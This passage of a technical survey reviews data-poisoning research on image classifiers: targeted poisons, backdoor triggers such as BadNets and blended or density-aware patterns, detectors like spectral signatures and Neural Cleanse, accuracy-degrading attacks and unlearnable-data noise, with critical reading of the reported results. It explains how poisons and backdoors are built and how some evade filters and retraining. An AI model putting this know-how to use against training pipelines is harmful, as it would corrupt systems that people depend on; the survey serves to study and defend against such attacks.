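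The results for gradient matching need caution. At the 8-level limit, the neighbour filter found on average only 19 of the 500 poisons and removed 205 images, yet the attack's success fell from 75% to 10% and the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the images should not lower accuracy by five points, so Han and colleagues may have trained the defended and undefended networks differently. This could explain part of the fall in attack success for every defence in this test, including SAGE. The evidence on bullseye polytope is stronger, because SAGE lowered that attack's success from 100% to zero with little loss of accuracy.

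The first two poisons may also be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisons, an inspector who checks images at random and never misses a poison would examine about 200 before finding two, and one who misses 86% would examine about 1,400. Han and colleagues expect the first examples to come from forensic work after an incident, which would be less work for the defender but would require that at least one attack had already been discovered.

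Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to SAGE. The most direct response would be to make the poisons less alike, so that the defender could learn little about the others from two confirmed examples. They acknowledge that this would challenge the method's central assumption, though the attacker might have to accept weaker poisons. They also left open what happens if the defender mistakes a poison for a clean image and includes it among the verified ones.

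### Protecting the most vulnerable images

Xu and colleagues suggest protecting the likely targets instead of cleaning the whole training set. A defender would rank these inputs by EPA and give the least steady ones extra protection, such as manual inspection, a comparison of several models' answers, or a certified defence. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack but does need the inputs in advance, which may be possible for a list of known faces but not for malware not yet written.

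Xu and colleagues did not test how much protection this would give. An attacker can compute the same ranking, though they argue that this only saves effort, since attackers could already find easy targets by trial and error. A defender who concentrated on the least steady images would also leave the steadiest planes exposed, and gradient matching succeeded on those nearly half the time. On TinyImageNet, gradient matching did better against the steadiest images, so a defender following the ranking would have given the extra protection to the wrong ones.

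## Experiments with triggers: making any marked input take the attacker's label

Poisons built around one photograph rarely work on another, so the attacker has to know the target in advance. A backdoor removes this requirement because the network learns, from training examples marked with a trigger, to give any marked input the attacker's label. It still classifies unmarked inputs correctly.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

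A network can learn a backdoor through ordinary training. If marked examples make up a share ε of the whole training set, the usual loss splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on marked examples with the attacker's labels).

A large network can make both parts small, because the trigger gives it a way to tell marked images from clean ones. An attacker who also wants to optimise the poisons faces another bilevel problem. With D, P and V again standing for the clean training data, the poisons and the clean validation examples, Cinà and colleagues write it as

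choose P to minimise (loss of θ* on V) + (loss of θ* on marked copies of inputs from V, with the attacker's labels), where θ* minimises the training loss on D and P together.

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second makes the trigger work. An ordinary test measures only accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 92% of 10,000 ordinary test images correctly and gives every marked image the attacker's label. Its test accuracy is still 92%, because none of the test images carries the trigger.

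A defender would have to guess the trigger to test for it directly. A black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels has 512 forms and fits in 676 positions on a 28 × 28 image, which gives 346,112 combinations. A computer could try all of these, but it could not try triggers of every possible size, shape and colour.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested what a dishonest contractor could do to a network without failing the customer's accuracy test. They first attacked a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was always dark in ordinary images. They added marked copies of randomly chosen training images, and the attack worked when these made up 10% of the training set.

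In the single-target attack, the model assigns one particular wrong label to marked images of one digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of marked images did not receive the attacker's label. Many later experiments make the model assign the same label to marked images from every class, as Khan and Abusaqer did with their white square.

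In the all-to-all attack, the wrong label depends on the true class, so a marked 0 is labelled 1, a marked 1 is labelled 2, and so on. The network therefore has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. It still gave more than 99% of marked images the intended wrong label, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

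| Trigger | Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered network) | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues concluded from average accuracy that these networks would pass a customer's tests. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

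An error-generic version of the attack trained the network to give marked signs a random wrong label. The poisoned network classified 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the untampered network. Attackers who use triggers to make a language model produce gibberish have a similar aim.

The backdoor partly survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the network's early layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network got 61.6% of marked signs right, compared with 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. When they first strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. They did not measure whether an attacker could still choose the wrong label.

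### A few dozen faces among 600,000

The attacker in BadNets controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training set but knows neither the model nor the other data. The paper's target was a face-recognition network with a clean accuracy of 97.83%, trained on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

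Their smallest attack added five noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data under another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The attack works only on near-copies of that photograph, so it is close to making the network memorise a single mislabelled image.

For a trigger that works on any face, they blended a fixed pattern into each photograph:

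marked image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × photograph.

The attacker can use a small α in training, where someone might inspect the images, and a larger one when attacking the trained model. Chen and colleagues blended a random noise pattern into 115 training images at an α of 0.2. The attack then succeeded 1.83% of the time when test images used an α of 0.1, 53.74% with 0.2 and 97.43% with 0.5. Clean accuracy stayed at 97.82%.

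In another version, the training faces had faint glasses drawn on them and the test faces had solid ones. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number gave a success rate of only 7.25%, perhaps because the frames cover less of the face.

The poisons' share of the images under the target's name matters more than their share of the whole dataset, because training drew 90 images per person in every epoch, however many that person had. A budget of 57 images is only about 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person had about 470 images, so adding 57 poisons would make them about 11% of the images under that person's name.

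### Correct labels and changing patterns

All these poisoned examples have wrong labels. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. This backdoor is harder to plant because the network can classify those images correctly without using the trigger.

Some clean-label attacks overlay a faint wave pattern or a natural-looking reflection on training images. Others use feature collision with a marked image from another class as the target, so the trigger does not have to appear in the training set.

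The size of the target class also limits how many images an attacker can poison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* that marking every image of one class in CIFAR-100, which has 100 equal classes, poisons only 1% of the training set. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit is about 0.1%.

Triggers can also be fixed or input-specific. A fixed trigger is the same patch or blended pattern in every input. An input-specific trigger is computed for each image, for example by a second network that hides a different faint pattern in each one. A person is less likely to notice such a pattern, and a defender has no common pattern to look for, but the poisoned network may need more examples to learn the trigger.

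### Marking images where clean data are sparse

Many backdoors with near-perfect success rates disappear when the defender trains the finished network a little more on clean images. Wang, Li and Wong (May 2026) argue in *DSA* that these backdoors are fragile because their marked images lie among clean ones in the network's feature space. Their density-aware sample-specific attack searches for emptier regions of that space.

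Let p(x) be how common an input x is among clean images, q(x) how common it is among marked ones, and c(x) the probability that a clean model gives x the attacker's label. A perfect learner trained on the poisoned data would give x that label with probability

[(1 − ε) × p(x) × c(x) + ε × q(x)] / [(1 − ε) × p(x) + ε × q(x)].

Suppose the budget ε is 1% and a clean model would never give an input x the attacker's label. The probability that the poisoned model gives x that label is 1% if x is equally common among clean and marked images, and 91% if x is a thousand times rarer among clean images than among marked ones.

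The attack's objective penalises any rise in this probability on clean images and any marked image that doesn't get the attacker's label. Both penalties favour regions with few clean images. The attacker trains one network to produce the triggers, which change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels, and another to estimate the ratio of p to q. Each network depends on the other, so the attacker updates them in turn.

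The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the rates after the defender retrained the network with a method called feature shift tuning, using clean images equal in number to 2% of the training set.

| Attack | Trigger | 0.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 5% poisoned, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Blended (from Chen and colleagues) | fixed pattern over the whole image | 92.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
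| SSBA | hidden pattern, different for each image | 48.3% | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| WaveAttack | fine detail computed for each image | 100% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Density-aware attack | computed for each image, in sparse regions | 97.8% | 100% | 87.8% |

At the 5% budget, clean accuracy under the density-aware attack was 91.3% before retraining and 88.0% after. Wang and colleagues say the backdoor persists because clean images rarely fall in the region where the marked images lie, so retraining on clean images hardly changes the network's output there. They put the attack's lead over the next best after retraining at 50 to 85 points, but their results range from about 30 points on TinyImageNet to nearly 100 on MNIST.

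The attack relies on a good clean model to design the triggers. In one CIFAR-10 test, which used a different retraining method, its success rate after the defence fell from 78.68% to 12.87% when the attacker designed the triggers with a much smaller model.

The SampDetox defence, which uses small perturbations of the images to find and remove poisons, also worked fairly well. It cut the attack's success rate to 16.97% and left clean accuracy at 90.27%. This hardly supports Wang and colleagues' statement that all the defences they tried failed, although the remaining success rate was more than twice that of any other attack in the test.

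### A hidden class instead of a trigger

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (June 2026) describe an attack that uses no trigger in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker takes images from a class outside the model's known classes, labels them as one of the known classes, and adds them to the training data. For example, if a model has no "cat" label, the attacker adds pictures of cats labelled "dog", and the model learns to classify cats as dogs. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an attack could get an unknown enemy classified as a friend.

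The experiments covered all 90 combinations of hidden class and wrong label on CIFAR-10, and another 90 on a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned models assigned the attacker's label to 93.4% of new images from the hidden class. Their clean accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On the TinyImageNet subset, the attack's success rate was 77.2%, and clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.0% for clean models. An ordinary test set can't reveal the attack because it contains only known classes.

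Even a clean model has to give each cat image one of its nine labels, so it will label some cats as dogs without any attack. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but the rate must average one in nine, or about 11%, over all the combinations, because each image gets exactly one label. The attack therefore accounts for most of the measured success.

The attacker poisoned a large share of the data by mislabelling every training image of the hidden class. These images made up 10% of the training set and half of all the images with the target label. Anyone who looked through the images with that label would see the problem, so the attack is most dangerous when the user receives a trained model without its training data.

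Yang and colleagues built a detector for this situation. It needs 30 clean images per known class and searches for an input that the model classifies confidently even though the model's internal features for that input resemble those of no known class. They report the area under the curve (AUC), normally the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Their measure is stricter because a detection also had to name the right target class. The AUC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the TinyImageNet subset. Each test included only ten clean models, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

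### Traces in the network's features

Defenders who have the training data can search it for poisons, but looking at raw pixels may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues filtered out the 5% of training images farthest from the average image, they removed none of their poisons.

The spectral-signature method, introduced in 2018, uses the network's internal features instead. It takes all the training images with one label, subtracts their average features, and finds the direction in which the features vary most. Each image's score is the square of its position along that direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) justifies the method by noting that all the poisons share the trigger, so their features line up with one another more than with those of clean images in the class.

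Activation clustering uses the same features but splits each class into two groups of similar images. If one group is much smaller than the other, the method flags the smaller group as poisoned.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, using a white 3 × 3 square as the trigger. Clustering flagged the smaller group if it made up at most 35% of its class. The table gives averages over five runs. The AUC is the chance that the spectral score ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

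| Dataset and share of training set poisoned | Poisons' share of the target class | Attack success | Spectral AUC | Poisons found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, when the attack worked best. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images, probably because half the class was poisoned and neither group fell under the 35% limit. Tamang did not check whether the two groups still separated poisoned images from clean ones.

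Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral score fails, but the way the score works suggests a reason. Suppose the average poison and the average clean image lie a distance d apart along the chosen direction. If poisons make up 9% of the class, the average poison lies about 0.91d from the class average, and the average clean image only 0.09d. At 50%, both lie 0.5d away, on opposite sides, and squaring removes the difference in sign. The score falls steadily as the poisons' share rises, which fits this account.

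An attacker could therefore defeat both methods by adding more poisons, but this would leave another trace. In the CIFAR-10 test, the target class grew to 10,000 images while the others shrank to an average of about 4,444. Counting the labels would reveal this in a dataset designed to have equal classes. Chen and colleagues note that the count is less useful for data like their face images, where some people naturally have many more pictures than others.

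Clustering can also raise false alarms. In two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none.

Spectral signatures do badly when the poisons share no visible pattern. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested them on code-generating models poisoned without an explicit trigger. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.34 out of 1.

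### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from it. For each class, the detector Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other images to that class. In a backdoored model, a small trigger is enough to do this for one class. For example, if most classes require changing dozens of pixels in an image of a digit but one requires changing only nine, that class is suspicious.

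The method assumes that one small pattern works on most images and that one class stands out from the rest. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes it as effective against patches but liable to miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as blends and warps. An all-to-all backdoor breaks the second assumption because the same trigger sends different classes to different labels.

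Neural Cleanse did not flag the density-aware attack on any of the three datasets that Wang and colleagues tried, because the attack gives each image its own trigger. The latent-class attack has no trigger to reconstruct, and Neural Cleanse's AUC against it was 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on the TinyImageNet subset.

### Results across many attacks and defences

Backdoor detectors often work well on the attacks their designers expected. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly designed and tested detectors against triggers that almost always work. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate might therefore leave a weaker signal for these detectors to find.

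Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. They then compared defences themselves, completing 2,798 successful runs. The spectral signatures defence often preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor active. On ImageNet, only Metasift kept attack success at 1% or less while preserving useful accuracy (roughly 66–80%). The other defences either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy too much for the model to be useful.

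Metasift did much worse on CIFAR-100 against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. It stopped the attack only by lowering clean accuracy to below 10%. Another defence, Trap and Replace, gave the best compromise, cutting the attack's success rate to about 22% but leaving clean accuracy at about 53%.

Several detectors had similar difficulty with *Checkerboard* (2026), another clean-label attack. In one test, the detector PoisonSpot flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 74% of the clean ones, so removing the flagged images would have increased the poisoned share of the training set. A defence's effectiveness can also vary widely between attacks on the same dataset. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored defences by how far they reduced attack success without harming accuracy, and one defence's score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.12 to 0.98.

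### From edited files to physical objects

Most of these success rates come from experiments in which software adds the exact trigger pixels to an image file. They are most relevant to systems that accept uploaded files, because the attacker can edit those files in the same way. Even then, the service may resize or compress the file and weaken a faint trigger. When a camera captures the trigger, its appearance varies with angle, distance and light, which the attacker can't fully control.

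Gu and colleagues tested their yellow-square backdoor on one photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it does, and the 95% measures only the network's confidence in that classification.

Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and then real reading glasses. Digitally edited poisons alone were not enough, so for each person tested, they also added 20 real photographs of the other four people in the same glasses to the training set. With 40 poisons in total, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons. With 80 poisons, the reading glasses worked in at least one of each person's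 five photographs. Chen and colleagues consider this a severe threat, and an attacker who can keep trying at a door camera may need only one angle that works.

Later work also reports mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that objects such as sunglasses and stickers can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *BadDet+* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors trained with artificial triggers transfer poorly to real traffic signs. Adding photographs of real triggers to the training data helps, but the attacker then has to collect them and get them into the victim's dataset.

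Physical triggers also cause problems for defenders. According to *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), earlier methods for reconstructing triggers could find small patches or noise spread over the image, but not ordinary objects like hats and sunglasses. *FIGhost* (2025) points out that attackers have less control over when a physical trigger works and which systems it affects, because a sticker or traffic cone, once in place, works on every vulnerable system that encounters it.

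## Experiments on overall accuracy: degrading a deep network through its data

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the network to keep working on ordinary inputs. Making the network fail on those inputs is harder than planting a backdoor, because it still learns to classify them correctly from the clean training data.

Some experiments add a small number of poisons to a clean training set. Others slightly alter all or most of the existing images without changing their labels, so that the images look normal but a network trained on them learns little of use. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, reserve the term "availability attack" for altering existing images and call adding poisons "indiscriminate" poisoning. Under the definitions used here, both designs are indiscriminate availability violations.

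The experiments' poisoning budgets are easy to confuse. Adding poisons equal to 100% of the clean set leaves half the training data clean, but altering every image leaves none of it clean.

### Anticipating how the network will retrain

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker chooses the poisons, and the learner then trains on them. This is the error-generic bilevel problem again, so the attacker has to predict how changing the poisons will change the trained network.

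The implicit gradient described earlier gives this prediction but involves the inverse of the Hessian. Lu, Kamath and Yu need only the product of that inverse with one vector, which they compute using conjugate gradient, an iterative method whose steps each take time proportional to the number of parameters. In each round, the attacker takes one step and the learner takes 20 ordinary training steps. After the last round, they train a network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data and measure its accuracy.

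The attack depends on updating the learner's network as the attack proceeds. On MNIST, the poisons lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 1.50 percentage points with these updates, but by only 0.02 without them. A simpler attack designed to maximise the learner's own training loss also failed, and a convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Examples that are hard to fit do not necessarily make a network worse at classifying other images.

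The attacker produces many poisons at once by training a second network to alter existing training images while keeping their labels, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisons. Against the convolutional network, this attack took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Back-gradient optimisation, which makes poisons one at a time, took 2,153 hours and lowered it by 0.09 points.

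Poisons made for the convolutional network also transferred well. They lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poisons made for logistic regression. Poisons made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. In experiments on small models, by contrast, simpler surrogates had usually produced poisons that transferred better.

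### Aiming at a chosen set of bad weights

In 2023, Lu and colleagues compared these results with the damage from changing a network's weights directly. Changing the convolutional network's weights by 50%, relative to their original size, could lower its accuracy by 24.78 points. The 2022 poisons had changed the weights by 74% but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. The poisons therefore moved the weights far enough to do more damage, but not in a very harmful direction.

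The 2023 attack, gradient cancelling, starts from a harmful set of weights and looks for poisons that would make training settle there. As the reachability condition requires, the poisons have to cancel the pull of the clean data at those weights. The attacker therefore minimises

½ × ‖(average clean gradient) + ε × (average poison gradient)‖²,

where ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The target weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to train a network during the search. Lu and colleagues changed only the images and kept their labels.

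The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The budgets are shares of the clean set.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Label flips, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 10% | Gradient cancelling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
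| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | not tested | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

For the label flips in the table, Lu and colleagues (2022) used a fixed rule that relabels class y as 10 − y and so leaves class 5 unchanged. They also report that adding as many flipped examples as clean ones lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks on MNIST by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. That is plausible for random flips, because the right label would still be about nine times as common as any particular wrong one. Under the fixed rule, the right label and one wrong label would be equally common for most digits, and accuracy should fall much further. Either way, a few wrong labels do little harm to these networks unless the attacker also optimises the images.

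Gradient cancelling can cause much of the intended accuracy loss without reaching the target weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the target weights would lower accuracy by 21.69 points, but producing them exactly would require a poison set at least a third the size of the clean set. With a budget of 3%, the attack still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points.

These figures overstate what an attacker could do with ordinary image files, because the poisons may contain pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poisons to that range, the drop in accuracy at a 3% budget shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected one. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results are from the unclipped attack. The attacker also knew the network's architecture and the clean training data.

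In tests on the digits 1 and 7, Lu, Kamath and Yu found that two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even though the number of poisons grew with it to keep the budget at 3%.

### How much damage can pass a filter

A defender can try to discard the poisons by removing outliers before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage remains possible when a linear classifier is trained on the remaining data. Their defender uses one filter to remove examples too far from the average of their class, and a second that measures this distance only along the line between the two class averages.

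Their bound starts with any model θ. If every poison has to pass the filter, the total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

(average loss on clean data) + ε × (highest loss on any example that passes the filter).

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total can't be higher than θ's. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't be higher than θ's total either. Suppose θ has an average clean loss of 0.02, the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 0.5, and the budget is 10% of the clean set. Whatever the attacker adds, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07. With the hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 7% of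 the clean training examples.

To find a tight bound, the algorithm repeatedly picks the permitted example on which θ has the highest loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The examples it picks also form an attack, which often does nearly as much damage as the bound allows. The bound applies to new data only if test and training loss are similar and the filter removes few useful clean examples.

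The results depended heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class averages, which a real defender wouldn't know. Even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean set, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on the digits 1 and 7 or on photographs of dogs and fish. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, poisons equal to only 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many irrelevant to the label, so the attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that passes the filter.

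A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poisons. With a 30% budget, the attacker could shift those averages, and therefore the filter, far enough to let more harmful poisons through. The error on the digits rose to 40%, although the filter with the true averages had guaranteed at most 7%. At budgets up to 5%, the digits were still safe.

### Clustered poisons

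Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to get past five common filters. Besides the two distance filters, they tested three that respectively remove examples with high training loss, examples far from the main directions of variation in the data, and examples far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

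The last three filters can fail when poisons lie close together. The neighbour filter, for instance, measures the distance from each example to its fifth nearest neighbour. A single poison in an empty region looks suspicious, but if the attacker puts six close together there, each has five neighbours very close to it. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss and helps them pass the loss filter.

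Clustering the poisoned points doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, any parameters an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the defender's filter is fixed and that, within each class, it permits any point between two permitted points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy.

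Clustering the poisons doesn't get them past the two distance filters, because a 3% budget barely moves the class averages. To evade these filters, the attacker restricts the search to examples that the filter would accept. One of the attacks first looks for "decoy" parameters, which have high test error but low training loss, and then computes poisons that lead training to them. Gradient cancelling is a later refinement of this method.

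The attacks added poisons equal to 3% of the clean set and raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the defender used. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's procedure. Koh and colleagues also warn that stronger regularisation can make the model more vulnerable by reducing its ability to fit the few poisons. Demontis and colleagues had suggested regularisation as a defence, but a defender would need to test it against attacks designed to pass the filter.

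These results are for linear classifiers, and the 2017 bound doesn't hold for deep networks because it requires a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. The evidence on filters for deep networks comes from experiments. The Sever defence calculates the gradient for each training example, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples whose gradients are most extreme in that direction. Lu and colleagues tested it on the convolutional network trained on MNIST. At a 3% budget, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.55 to 5.55 points, or from 5.87 to 4.36 when the attacker clipped the poisons. At 10%, it reduced the drop only from 20.10 to 16.55 points. The defender removed as many examples as the attacker had added, a number that a real defender would have to guess.

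### Images that teach a network nothing useful

The other design makes a whole dataset unsuitable for training. Here the attacker may be the data's owner, who publishes photographs but wants to stop others from training on them without permission. The owner changes each image slightly before publishing it and doesn't need to know what kind of network someone will train.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed error-minimising noise for this purpose in 2021. For each image, the owner computes a faint pattern that makes the correct label easier for a surrogate network to predict. A network trained on these images can use the patterns to classify them, and its loss soon approaches zero. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's score is that class's predicted probability minus one. If the pattern raises that probability from 10% to 99%, the gradient shrinks in size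 from 0.9 to 0.01. Such small gradients barely change the network's weights, so it learns little about what the objects look like and fails on new images, which don't have the patterns.

Liam Fowl and colleagues studied the opposite approach, error-maximising noise, in the same year. The owner changes an image so that a surrogate network misclassifies it, but keeps the correct label. For example, the owner could add features that make the surrogate classify a dog as a cat. A new network trained on many such images learns features but attaches them to the wrong classes. It connects the cat-like features with the label "dog", so it may later classify real cats as dogs.

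In both cases, the noise acts like a backdoor trigger that is present in training but missing from the test images. A third method, which Da Yu and colleagues used in 2022, supports this explanation. It uses simple patterns that even a linear classifier can tell apart, and it needs no surrogate network to compute them. When Yu and Sakuma applied these patterns to every CIFAR-10 training image, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images was 19.1%, about the same as with error-minimising noise.

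### When some of the images stay clean

These methods need control of almost all the training data. The table gives Yu and Sakuma's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network reached 94.1% accuracy when trained on clean data. The column headings give percentages of the whole training set. The noise could change each pixel by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels.

| Method | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered | 100% altered |
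|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Error-maximising noise | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Simple separable patterns | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Parameter matching | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

With error-minimising noise, leaving one image in five clean raised accuracy from 19.2% to 90.9%. The noise patterns don't help classify the clean images, so the network has to learn real features to reduce its loss on them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy from 26.7% to 59.3%, close to the 62.1% from clean data.

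A model trained on a mixture of altered and clean images can reach high accuracy even if the protection worked, because the clean images may have been enough on their own. Checking this would require a comparison with training on the clean part alone. Yu and Sakuma compare the mixture with a fully clean dataset instead, which doesn't show whether the altered images contributed anything.

Their own method, parameter matching, is designed to lower accuracy even when some images stay clean. They argue that earlier methods fail because the attacker wants a high loss on clean images, while the learner, who has some clean images, lowers the loss on exactly that kind of data. Parameter matching instead steers training toward a chosen bad model, as gradient cancelling does.

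The owner trains two networks side by side. One learns from the owner's images with random wrong labels, together with some clean images, and becomes the bad model. The other learns from the same images with correct labels and added noise. After each training step, the owner adjusts the noise to reduce

‖θ(bad, next) − θ(noisy, next)‖² / ‖θ(bad, next) − θ(bad, current)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two networks divided by the squared length of the bad network's last step. The division keeps the measure useful late in training, when the steps become small. If the noise works, correctly labelled images have much the same effect on the weights as wrongly labelled ones.

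The owner doesn't need the other party's clean images. For the results in the table, the owner used different images of the same kind. On the mixtures of clean and altered images, accuracy was within three points of what it was when the owner had the other party's own images. With 80% of the images altered, accuracy fell by more than 30 points on three of the four datasets tested, and by about 25 on the ImageNet subset.

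The method needs strong noise. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, accuracy was still 90.9% when the noise was limited to 8 brightness levels and 78.0% when it was limited to 16. Yu and Sakuma describe the noise as imperceptible, but they needed 25 levels, which is about a tenth of the full range and three times the limit in the common benchmark for attacks on single images.

The method also needs a large share of the data. Altering 20% of the images left accuracy at 88.4%, even with the strongest noise. Yu and Sakuma consider a minimum of 40% acceptable because diluting the altered images further would require collecting a great deal of clean data. That is reasonable for the publisher of a large, specialised dataset, but it doesn't help someone who posts a few hundred photographs that end up in a collection of millions.

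### Countermeasures to protected data

The trainer can also try to weaken the noise's effect. In adversarial training, the network learns from versions of each image changed to be as hard as possible to classify. This raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.9% when parameter matching had altered every CIFAR-10 image, but only from 60.2% to 63.4% when it had altered 80% of them. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 67.1% in the 80% case. All of these results are far below the accuracy from clean data.

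A countermeasure can make the damage worse. Orthogonal projection stops the network from relying on the most predictive features, which should remove simple shortcuts, but it lowered accuracy to 47.2% when parameter matching had altered 80% of the images. Other researchers have proposed compressing the images to remove the noise.
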